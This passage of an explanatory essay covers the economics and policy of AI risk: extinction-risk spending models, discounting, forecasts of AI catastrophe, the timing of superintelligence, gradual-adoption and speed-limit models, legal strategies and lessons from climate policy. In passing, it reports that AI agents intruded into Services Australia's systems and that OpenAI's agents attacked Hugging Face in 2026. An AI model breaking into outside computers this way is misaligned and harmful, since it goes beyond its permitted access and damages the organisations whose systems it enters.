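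The case for spending more doesn't depend on them. If the risk were 5%, spending the same year's GDP would lower it by 1.25 points, a reduction worth $125,000 per person. Jones's slides also suggest spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP. That is about $300 per American, or $3,000 over ten years, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.97%. It is an open question whether the spending would achieve even that, but this is a far easier test to pass. Most of the benefit would be an externality, and Jones asks, without answering, whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for such work.

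### Discounting and future people

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. How much this matters depends partly on the discount rate, the percentage by which welfare counts for less with each year it lies in the future. At 2% a year, welfare a century from now counts about a seventh as much as the same welfare today, while at 0.1% it counts about nine tenths as much.

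A lower discount rate normally makes extinction look worse, because it gives the future more weight. With γ = 2 and unlimited consumption from AI, Jones finds that the highest acceptable risk drops from 7.1% to 3.1% when he lowers the rate by about one and a half percentage points, and that it approaches zero as the total discount approaches zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because longer lives benefit every future generation and those generations count for nearly as much as the present one.

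Much of that 91% comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean ever more people. In another example, he fixes the number of births instead and doubles the length of life, and the highest acceptable risk is then 50%. Both results depend on comparing futures by adding up welfare across all the years people live. Someone who thinks humanity's survival matters for its own sake, beyond the sum of individual lives, would reject both.

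### Small chances of enormous losses

Jones's sums stay finite because extinction has a fixed value of zero. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman showed that such sums can become infinite without that floor. He argued that people have too little data to rule out extreme warming, so the probability of worse outcomes falls only slowly, a pattern statisticians call a *fat tail*.

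Suppose that each halving of consumption is half as likely as the one before. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people after each halving. Each step therefore adds twice as much as the one before to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future (½ × 4 = 2), and the total grows without limit. Society should then give up almost anything today to protect itself. Weitzman called this result the *dismal theorem*. He argued that analysts must set a limit somewhere, for instance through the value of a life, and that their answer then depends on a limit they can't observe. He didn't think that anyone should really pay an infinite amount.

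William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probability of extreme outcomes has to fall slowly enough as they become more severe, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if the second condition were true. If they did, they would spend everything they had on protection against remote dangers such as asteroids. He also found that his climate model produced a catastrophe only when the climate was highly sensitive to greenhouse gases, the damage was severe and there was a failure to respond.

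The last part of Nordhaus's reply applies poorly to AI. People can watch the climate warm over decades and cut emissions, but they might have little time to react to a sudden loss of control. His first point applies well, since extinction is a terrible but finite loss in a model like Jones's. Even so, very small probabilities can dominate the result. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should give up a substantial share of its consumption to avoid extinction even in a case where the long-run risk seems almost negligible. The result was strongest when they discounted the future little and expected AI to bring fast growth. A government following such results would have to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, which nobody can do with confidence.

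### Where the probabilities come from

Jones relies on a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those they contacted. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The 10% figure came from a question that mentioned people's inability to control AI. That is only one route to the outcome, so the estimate should have been no higher than 5%.

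For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute instead brought together 169 people in 2022, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, to exchange arguments over several months. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The debate barely narrowed the gap. Both surveys predate today's models, so they are weak evidence of what researchers believe in 2026.

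At the other end, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75% chance of catastrophe in a worked example. That figure applies only if nobody slows AI development, and it covers any irreversible loss of human control, which is broader than extinction.

If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the superforecasters' 0.38% is below all of Jones's cut-offs for 10% growth, and 75% is above them all. The experts' 3% falls between the cut-offs for γ = 2 and γ = 3, so at 3% the decision depends on γ, whose value economists also dispute.

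Little evidence shows which group is right. Nobody would be alive to score a forecast of extinction that came true. Superforecasters have better records in general, but Todd found that they have recently done worse than the other group on AI. The surveys also measure a slightly different risk from the one in Jones's spending model, which is the risk if nobody pays to reduce it. A respondent who says 5% may be assuming that governments will step in.

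### The case that slower is riskier

Jones's comparison counts only ordinary deaths in a world without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that standing still is dangerous too. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already exist, and if the yearly risk from them never falls, a catastrophe will eventually happen. The total risk at each level of technology is roughly the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years spent at that level. Suppose that pathogens carry a 0.1% risk a year until better vaccines arrive. If the vaccines take 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. If all technology advances twice as fast, they take 25 years and the total is about 2.5%.

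They add that richer societies will pay more for safety because, as people get richer, they value another dollar of consumption less and survival more, which is also why γ matters to Jones. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as countries grow, as some kinds of pollution have done, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad objected that a 2020 version of the model tied risk to consumption, although the worst dangers probably come from technology itself. In the 2024 version, risk depends directly on technology, and people can lower it by giving up consumption. For risk to fall eventually, governments still have to make that sacrifice sensibly.

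How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish *state risk*, which builds up while a dangerous technology exists, from *transition risk*, which comes from developing something new. Speed reduces state risk. But if building the first superintelligence is a single gamble, building it five years earlier only brings the gamble forward. And if hurried experiments are more dangerous than careful ones, speed increases the risk, as they acknowledge in a later passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces. In the 2025 version of their paper, they still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

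Their result also concerns technology as a whole. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and this acceleration reduces humanity's chance of long-term survival to zero. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, nevertheless concludes from this work that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. The model doesn't support that conclusion, because a country can slow AI while speeding up vaccines.

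### The death toll of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more direct case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure most of what kills them. He considers only people who are already alive, a standpoint philosophers call *person-affecting*.

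In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

This arithmetic is correct on average, but few people would want the gamble. At a 97% risk, everyone almost certainly dies at once, and the average stays high enough only because of the small chance of an extremely long life. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%. Discounting future years at 3% a year, which Bostrom uses as a medium rate, lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 44%, provided that the quality of life does not improve.

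Bostrom doesn't recommend launching immediately at such odds, since people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. On his figures, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile when safety research lowers that risk by more than about two percentage points (2.5% of the 80% chance of success). The longest delays come when research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and needn't last long if it is very fast. In most of his cases, these delays last less than ten years.

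Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built human-level AI and can study the actual system. He therefore prefers to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before wide deployment. Companies would have to stop just when their product had become most valuable, probably with rivals close behind. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

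Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. By Bostrom's reasoning, Häggström, at 58, should be more willing than a young person to take the risk, because he has less time to wait for a cure. But he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Young and healthy people have more to lose, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that it leaves out future generations, and counting them can reverse the conclusion. He had shown in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make humanity's survival more likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* estimates that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and warns that people who care mainly about their own survival would gamble more.

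Bostrom's conclusions about timing and Jones's about spending both depend on how much danger safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan describes a scenario in which an AI company first puts all its compute into safety research, then develops its models at the usual pace while putting its spare compute into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. That trade would be well worth making by almost any of the standards above. But Gan took the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the 8% figure depends on safety research making at least a certain amount of progress each month. If it makes less, the company would have to wait longer or accept more danger, and it might not find out which until the delay had begun.

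## Deciding how fast to go while the risks are uncertain

A government has to choose a pace for AI before anyone has measured how dangerous it is. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, jobs, habits and cities depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s that considered dust from unsurfaced roads the most serious problem with cars.

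Laws can also come too early. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They expect AI to be harder still to legislate for, because it improves quickly and even its developers don't always know at first what a new model can do.

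### What it is worth to wait

Waiting is useful when a step is hard to undo and people will know more later. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open *option value*. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even if it later became clear that they harmed learning.

Suppose a ministry can put AI tutors in every school for ten years. The tutors are worth $10 million a year if they help pupils and do $30 million of damage a year if they don't, and the ministry puts the chance of damage at 20%. If it can't withdraw them later, it should expect

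0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 million a year, or $20 million over ten years.

Now suppose a one-year trial in a few schools would show whether the tutors help. The ministry gives up the first year of benefits but uses the tutors afterwards only if they work, so it should expect 0.8 × 10 × 9 = $72 million. The option to decide later is worth $52 million.

If the ministry could withdraw the tutors as soon as the damage appeared, it should put them in every school immediately, because it would expect to gain $2 million in the first year and the same $72 million afterwards. So the case for waiting depends on whether people can undo the step and whether they can learn about the harm without taking that step.

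### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman build a model of an economy with many sectors, such as schools, banks and hospitals, in which the government can't be sure whether a new technology is dangerous. It works like this:

1. Each sector starts with an old technology, which improves by 2% a year. It can switch to a new one, which improves faster.
2. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster reveals the danger after 20 years on average.
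3. After a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage worth between one and five times its output. Each has a 50% chance of being able to switch back. The others suffer the damage for good.
4. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will happen.

A disaster here could mean disinformation that harms democracy, mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks. The damage grows as the technology becomes more capable, because people can do more harm by misusing it.

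The probability that the technology is dangerous after t quiet years is

μ = 0.2 × e^(−0.05t) / (0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−0.05t)).

It falls from 20% at the start to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40.

A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected cost of being unable to switch back:

N − O > μ × 0.05 × 0.5 × [O / (0.04 − 0.02) + (d − 1) × N / (0.04 − g)]

N is the sector's output this year with the new technology, and O is its output with the old one. The 0.05 is the yearly chance that a dangerous technology causes its disaster, and the 0.5 is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The damage is d times the sector's output, and output with the new technology grows at rate g. Dividing by the 4% discount rate minus a growth rate adds up the losses over all future years.

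In year 30, with g at 2.6%, the new technology produces 119.7 if the old one produces 100, so switching gains 19.7 that year. The chance of a disaster in that year which also traps the sector is 5.3% × 5% × 50%, or about 0.13%. If that happened, a sector with damage of twice its output would lose about 13,550 in total. Its expected loss is 17.9, which is less than the gain, so it should switch. A sector with damage of three times its output has an expected loss of 29.2 and should wait. The cut-off is damage of 2.16 times output. Since damage is spread evenly between one and five times output, 29% of sectors fall below the cut-off.

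Repeating the calculation for other years, and for a technology that grows by 3.8%, gives these results:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should use it, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should use it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

With 2.6% growth, no sector should use the technology for the first 18 years. Adoption then speeds up, because society can accept roughly twice as much potential damage each time the probability of danger halves.

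### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

From about year 22, the better technology should spread more slowly. At year 30, a sector using the 3.8% technology gains 72 a year instead of 20, or 3.6 times as much. But the damage in a sector that can't switch back is about ten times as large, because the damage grows faster in all the later years. Delay also sacrifices relatively little of the technology's value, since most of it lies in the distant future.

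This result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 4%, growth of 3.8% almost cancels the discounting, so damage centuries from now still counts for a lot. At 6%, with everything else unchanged, the order reverses, and the faster technology should reach every sector by about year 24, compared with about year 32 for the slower one. The model also stops working when the new technology grows faster than the discount rate, because the value of the future becomes infinite. It therefore can't describe the 10% growth that Jones considers without a much higher discount rate.

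The inputs are also rough. Acemoglu and Lensman took the growth rates from a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, doubled a survey's 10% estimate of existential risk to allow for lesser disasters, and simply assumed the range of damage. They also valued a gamble at its average result, which leaves out the reluctance to risk everything that mattered so much in Jones's model. The 18-year figure is therefore much less reliable than the general point that adoption should start slowly when people can't reverse it.

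Waiting probably has more downsides than the model suggests, because the model assumes that people learn about the danger, and the technology improves, at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. AI companies fund better AI systems partly with their customers' money. The model covers the spread of AI through the economy, so it can't show whether a government should slow the development of new AI systems.

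### A tax for each sector, or a temporary ban

Companies switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose that a sector's damage is four times its output but its company bears only half of that. In year 30 the company has the same expected loss as the sector with damage of two, 17.9, so it switches. It ought to wait until about year 40. The right tax equals the expected damage that it ignores:

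0.13% × (4 − 2) × 119.7 / (0.04 − 0.026) = 22.6

The tax is more than the 19.7 the company would gain, so the company waits. If people learn about the danger faster than the technology grows, the tax falls towards zero as the years pass without a disaster.

A government would need a separate estimate of the damage in every sector. A single tax for the whole economy can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, so it works only if the companies that do the most harm also bear most of that harm. That condition may not hold for disinformation, which could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media company.

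Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies in sectors with low potential damage can adopt the technology freely, while those in sectors with high potential damage can't use it until a set date. (The term more often means a supervised space where companies test products under lighter rules.) When the model's sectors differ only in their damage, some sandbox always works better than leaving companies alone, and combining a sandbox with a single tax works better than either by itself. This looks more practical than a separate tax for each sector. Officials would still have to judge which sectors are most dangerous, but they wouldn't need an exact figure for each.

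### When only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans drops the assumption that people can learn about a technology without using it. In his model, wider use makes people more likely to discover a hidden harm.

Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 a year, that a harmful AI would also cause damage of 40 a year, and that next year counts 90% as much as this year. Without any learning, a government should allow AI only if the probability of harm is below 25% (10/40). But suppose that a year of full use reveals the truth and that people can then stop. At a 30% probability of harm, the government should expect

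- a loss of 2 in the first year (10 − 0.3 × 40)
- a gain of 6.3 in the second (0.9 × 0.7 × 10), since it continues only if AI is harmless.

Its net gain is 4.3, so it should proceed despite expecting a loss at first. With these numbers, it should accept any probability of harm up to 39%.

If people can't reverse adoption, partial adoption is often best. At a 20% probability of harm, a government that couldn't learn would adopt AI everywhere, but one that can learn should be more cautious and start at about 69% of full use. At 28%, a government that couldn't learn wouldn't adopt AI at all, but one that can should be bolder and start at about 42%. These figures come from solving the 2024 manuscript's equations directly, because two of its solutions contain algebra slips.

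The right model depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a drug is toxic because the chemistry is the same inside the laboratory and outside it. Gans doubts that laboratory tests work as well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, a short trial might show that AI discourages pupils by making their essays hard to assess, yet miss the benefit of personal tuition over several years. A new social media algorithm could look harmless in a trial but do harm once everyone used it.

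His argument also depends on somebody noticing the harm. In his model, full use is certain to reveal it. That seems optimistic, because when AI agents entered outside computers in 2026, Services Australia did not hear about the intrusion into its systems until nearly three months later. Without a duty to report incidents, wider use might cause more harm and add little knowledge. Learning from use also doesn't help with a disaster that kills everyone or leaves people unable to stop the system.

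Gans also recommends paying for several different designs of AI. If the dominant one proved harmful, a government could steer companies towards an existing alternative. This would reduce the Collingridge dilemma by making late changes easier.

### A cap on the rate of scaling

A regulator may not know whether learning about the risks comes from use or from the passage of time, and AI companies usually know more than it does. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning and look for the rule that does best in the worst case, whatever the company might know or learn.

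Their answer is an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator caps how far the company may scale up its technology. It sets the cap at the scale it would itself choose given what it knows, and revises the cap as it learns more. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it.

This works because the company is more eager than society. Suppose that the next step brings a benefit of 10 if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, society suffers damage of 100, of which the company bears 20. If p is the probability of danger, the company goes ahead when

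(1 − p) × 10 > p × 20, so p < 33%,

while society should go ahead only when

(1 − p) × 10 > p × 100, so p < 9%.

Any news bad enough to stop the company would therefore also have stopped the regulator. Society gets the outcome the regulator planned if the company scales up to the cap, and does at least as well if the company stops earlier because of something it has learned.

A tax is less reliable than a hard limit. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) examines a tax that rises steadily with the amount of risky research. In the worst case, the company learns nothing at first, and then each period without bad news leaves it just optimistic enough to pay the tax and continue, although a regulator with the same information would stop. The damage can then be unlimited. A hard limit prevents this, though it sometimes stops a technology that would have turned out safe.

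The speed limit also has a political advantage. If the technology has finitely many levels, then among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would always want to keep later. A government may threaten to stop all scaling at some fixed point, but companies will doubt the threat if they expect the government to change its mind when scaling reaches that point.

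The theorem depends on demanding assumptions. The technology is either good or bad, nobody can scale it back down, and a single company always knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator can see how far the company has scaled and can enforce the cap. It must also be able to work out which scaling path it would choose itself, and much of the disagreement is about that path. The theorem supports a type of rule but doesn't give a number for the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how it would be enforced.

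They also remarked in June 2026 that a pause in 2023 now looks premature, because stronger models had done no significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The next month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The damage was modest, so the attack hardly refutes their view, but it shows how quickly a judgement based on a lack of serious incidents can become outdated.

### Rivals and deadlines

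None of these models includes a foreign rival. For local harms, this may not matter much. A country that keeps AI tutors out of its schools protects its own pupils whatever its neighbours do, and it can learn from their experience. For harms that cross borders, such as an engineered disease, a country that waits alone gives up the technology's benefits and may suffer the disaster anyway. It may also lose its influence over how others build the technology.

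Gan accounts for a rival indirectly, through a deadline. The government promises to keep the chance of catastrophe in any month below a *risk ceiling*, and to have each new level of capability arrive by a *development deadline* so that a rival can't overtake. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

In Gan's scenario, the company needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so there are 30 months in total. Without safety research, the monthly danger from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the research would have to halve it 5.8 times (2^5.8 ≈ 57). If all the company's compute went into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.

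That fits within 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the work misses the deadline, and no rule can achieve both a strict limit on danger and a short delay. Gan finds a rule that achieves both if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Between 57% and 69%, it is unknown whether such a rule exists. These figures, like Gan's earlier ones, are based on judgement, not measurement. A politician who promises both the limit and the short delay may therefore be promising something impossible.

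Gan's model also shows how a badly designed slowdown can backfire. Suppose safety research achieves nothing. Requiring the company to reserve minimum shares of its compute for customers and safety, which leaves only 7.7% for developing stronger models, then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points. The early models are fairly safe, and compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that catching up quickly doesn't make each step more dangerous, which many people would question.

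### Three legal strategies

Lawyers and policy writers have reached very different conclusions from the same uncertainty.

The *precautionary principle* puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky. Under its strictest form, a developer may not proceed until it has shown that its system is safe. The European Union uses a milder version, in which it weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating.

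*Permissionless innovation*, a phrase associated with the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, reverses the burden of proof. People may try new things without asking permission, and the law deals with harm when it occurs. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson makes the related argument that courts can handle AI with the existing law of negligence, contract, property and crime, because fraud is still fraud when someone commits it with a new tool.

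Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call *radical optionality*, in which a government avoids heavy regulation for now but quickly builds the expertise, information and legal powers it would need to regulate well later.

| Strategy | What a government would do now | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Require a licence for each new frontier model, and refuse it until the developer proves the model safe | When nobody can prove safety, or when delay costs more than the harm it prevents |
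| Permissionless innovation | Pass no law specific to AI, enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards | When victims don't know who harmed them, or when money can't repair the damage |
| Optionality | Require reports on models and incidents, protect whistleblowers, hire experts, test models and secure them against theft | When the government learns of a danger but can't act on it in time |

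Precaution makes most sense when people can't undo a step but can learn by waiting, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Its weakness is that the harm from delay is hard to see. For example, nobody can name the patients whom an undeveloped drug would have saved, even though people know who was hurt by a dangerous one. Some scholars defend precaution by arguing that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent such a loss, for instance by stopping a pandemic. If both developing AI and holding it back could lead to an infinite loss, the argument doesn't favour either choice.

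Permissionless innovation fits Gans's reversible case, in which people discover the harm by using the technology and can then stop. Dickinson adds that lawmakers tend to panic about new inventions, as they did about comic books and video games, and that large companies shape the resulting rules. After a Mississippi law required social media platforms to check their users' ages, the small platform Bluesky withdrew from the state, and Mastodon, another small network, said it didn't have the means to comply.

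Existing law would let Hugging Face sue OpenAI for the attack on its systems, but only because OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. Courts also can't compensate people for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or kills the claimants. Winter and Bullock point out that nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, so people who support permissionless innovation usually doubt that AI will become that powerful. Dickinson doesn't oppose legal changes that are rare, modest and general. A duty to report serious computer intrusions, whether by a person or an AI agent, might meet those conditions.

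Optionality requires the least of companies. The US government once proposed a rule requiring frontier developers to report their safety tests and security measures to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Winter and Bullock also want Congress to give CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, a permanent legal basis and more money. The equivalent British institute has roughly ten times CAISI's funding.

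Winter and Bullock go too far in saying that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. They argue that a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over, but nearly any project would pass that test. Governments would still have to choose between projects, and skilled people are scarcer than money. Critics also worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that testing models or protecting whistleblowers gives officials little power to abuse.

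A prepared government still has to act, and that is a harder problem. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents or entrench itself. That fear is reasonable, but without such powers, officials who discover a serious danger might have to wait for new legislation, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

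A government can combine the strategies, because they suit different harms. It could leave AI tutors largely to existing law, bar unproven systems from controlling power stations and improve its ability to test new models. Optionality would also help a regulator set a better speed limit by giving it better information.

### Triggers, sunset clauses and review dates

A *trigger* lets a legislature decide in advance how to respond if a danger appears. For example, a law could require developers to restrict access to any model that passes a certain test of hacking ability until outside experts have examined it. The restriction applies only if a model passes the test, and officials don't need a new law to impose it.

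The trigger has to come early enough for the government to respond before the risk is too high. In Gan's scenario, a company going at full speed exceeds the risk ceiling shortly after month 13, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. If a government needs six months to respond, it has to see the warning by month 7, when the models still look fairly safe. An automatic response would leave more time to gather evidence.

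A regulatory threshold also has to measure the right thing. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock argue that this threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its strong R1 model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the comparison is loose, but the threshold would clearly have needed revision. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because it can act faster than a legislature, but unelected officials would then decide which companies the law covers.

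A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A *review date* requires someone to examine the law but leaves it in force unless the legislature changes it. The difference matters most when legislators can't agree, because a law with a sunset clause lapses while a law with a review date continues. A sunset clause therefore suits rules against repairable harm, where an outdated rule may do more damage than a lapse, while a review date is safer for rules against irreparable harm.

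A law with an end date can still be inflexible. In 2025 a bill before the US Senate would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, until senators voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Ten years is a very long time in a field that changes within months, and the states would have lost their chance to learn from different rules. The date should also depend on events. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, letting dangerous sectors use the technology becomes safer as time passes without a disaster, so a law based on that reasoning should lift its ban on the planned date only if there has been no serious incident.

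Companies will also prepare for the end of a limit. If a ban on larger models expires on a known day, they can buy chips beforehand and suddenly jump to much larger models when it ends. A cap that rises in steps would prevent that jump and let the regulator stop after any step.

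## What climate policy shows about taxes, subsidies and treaties

Climate change is an externality of energy technology. People who burn coal, oil and gas get heat and transport, while the carbon dioxide warms the planet for everyone, including people who aren't born yet. Governments have used subsidies, taxes and bans to try to limit this harm for more than thirty years.

To phase out coal power, Britain subsidised wind farms, charged power stations extra for their carbon emissions from 2013, and announced a ban in 2015. Coal supplied about 40% of British electricity in 2012, and the last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024. The ban met little resistance by then, because the carbon charge and competition from other power sources had already made coal much less profitable.

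### What carbon prices did to emissions

A carbon price makes companies or households pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they release, through a tax or through permits that companies trade under a cap. More than 70 such schemes exist. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) screened 16,748 articles and found 80, covering 21 schemes, that compared emissions under a carbon price with an estimate of what emissions would have been without one.

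In published studies, introducing a carbon price cut emissions by 10.4% on average. Journals prefer to publish studies that find a clear effect, which inflates this average. It falls to 6.8%, with a plausible range of 5.6% to 8.1%, when it includes only the estimates with enough statistical power to detect a real effect reliably, about 30% of the total.

Before that correction, the results for four of the best-known schemes were:

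| Scheme | Average price per tonne | Cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for power stations in north-eastern US states | $3 | 21% |
| Eight pilot permit schemes in China | Under $8 | 13.1% |
| European Union permits | $20 | 7.3% |
| British Columbia's carbon tax | $18 | 5.4% |

The largest emissions cuts came under the lowest carbon prices, but that isn't a reason for a government to keep its price low. China still had many cheap ways to cut emissions. The American scheme began just as shale gas became cheap, so power companies could replace coal at little cost. Within one country, a higher price should still cut emissions further. Research on fuel prices in general finds that a 1% rise lowers consumption by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run.

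An earlier review by the political scientist Jessica Green estimated that carbon pricing cuts emissions by only 0% to 2% a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues criticise her for having no transparent method of combining the studies. The two reviews may disagree less than they appear to, because annual cuts add up. If a carbon price lowers emissions by an extra 1% every year, they will be about 7% lower after seven years.

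The evidence has other weaknesses. Nearly half the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, although leaving them out hardly changed the average. More than 50 of the existing schemes have never been evaluated. Fewer than ten studies cover average prices above $30 a tonne. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 2023 that a tonne does about $190 of harm, though that figure depends heavily on the discount rate. Researchers therefore know a good deal about the effects of low carbon prices but very little about those of a tax as high as the estimated harm.

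Such a tax would also have to survive elections. Australia repealed its carbon tax after two years. Canada stopped charging consumers for carbon in April 2025, and British Columbia ended its consumer tax on the same day, after almost 17 years. Drivers see the cost at the petrol pump every week, while the benefit is spread across the world and over centuries.

### What subsidies did to the price of solar power

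*Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (Roser, 2020) reports that solar panels cost $106 per watt in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. The price fell by about 20% each time the world's total solar capacity doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in capacity, reduce the price to 11% of its starting level (0.8^10 = 0.107).

Subsidies paid for many of those doublings. From 2000, German grid operators had to buy solar power under 20-year contracts at about 51 euro cents a kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price. Factories, increasingly in China, expanded to meet the demand. *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, by Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018), attributes about 60% of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market and so gave companies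 a reason to do research and build bigger factories.

Solar subsidies were at first an extremely expensive way to cut emissions. Kenneth Gillingham and James Stock (2018), in *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, list estimates from $140 to $2,100 per tonne of emissions avoided. They add that such estimates leave out the benefit to later buyers, which is a positive externality. For example, a family in Pakistan that puts a cheap panel on its roof today gains from what German electricity customers paid twenty years ago.

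The subsidies helped the climate because they made a clean substitute cheaper than the polluting product. If Germany had spent the same money on making all energy cheaper, emissions would probably have risen. The equivalent for AI would be to subsidise protective technologies rather than AI in general.

The United States has shown how fast a government can withdraw its support. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which gave large tax credits for wind farms, solar power and electric cars. On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed a law that ended most of them early:

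- Buyers of new electric cars lost a credit of up to $7,500 after 30 September 2025.
- Households lost their credit for solar panels at the end of 2025.
- Wind and solar farms had to begin construction by 4 July 2026, or else start operating by the end of 2027.

In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions of those gases from cars. The agency abolished the limits at the same time, and opponents sued.

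Solar panels stayed cheap after the politicians who subsidised them left office. A carbon tax cuts emissions mainly while it is in force, but the knowledge of how to make a panel for 38 cents a watt remains after a subsidy ends. A government that expects its successor to reverse its AI policy therefore has a reason to fund safety methods that anyone can keep using.

### Why countries wait for each other

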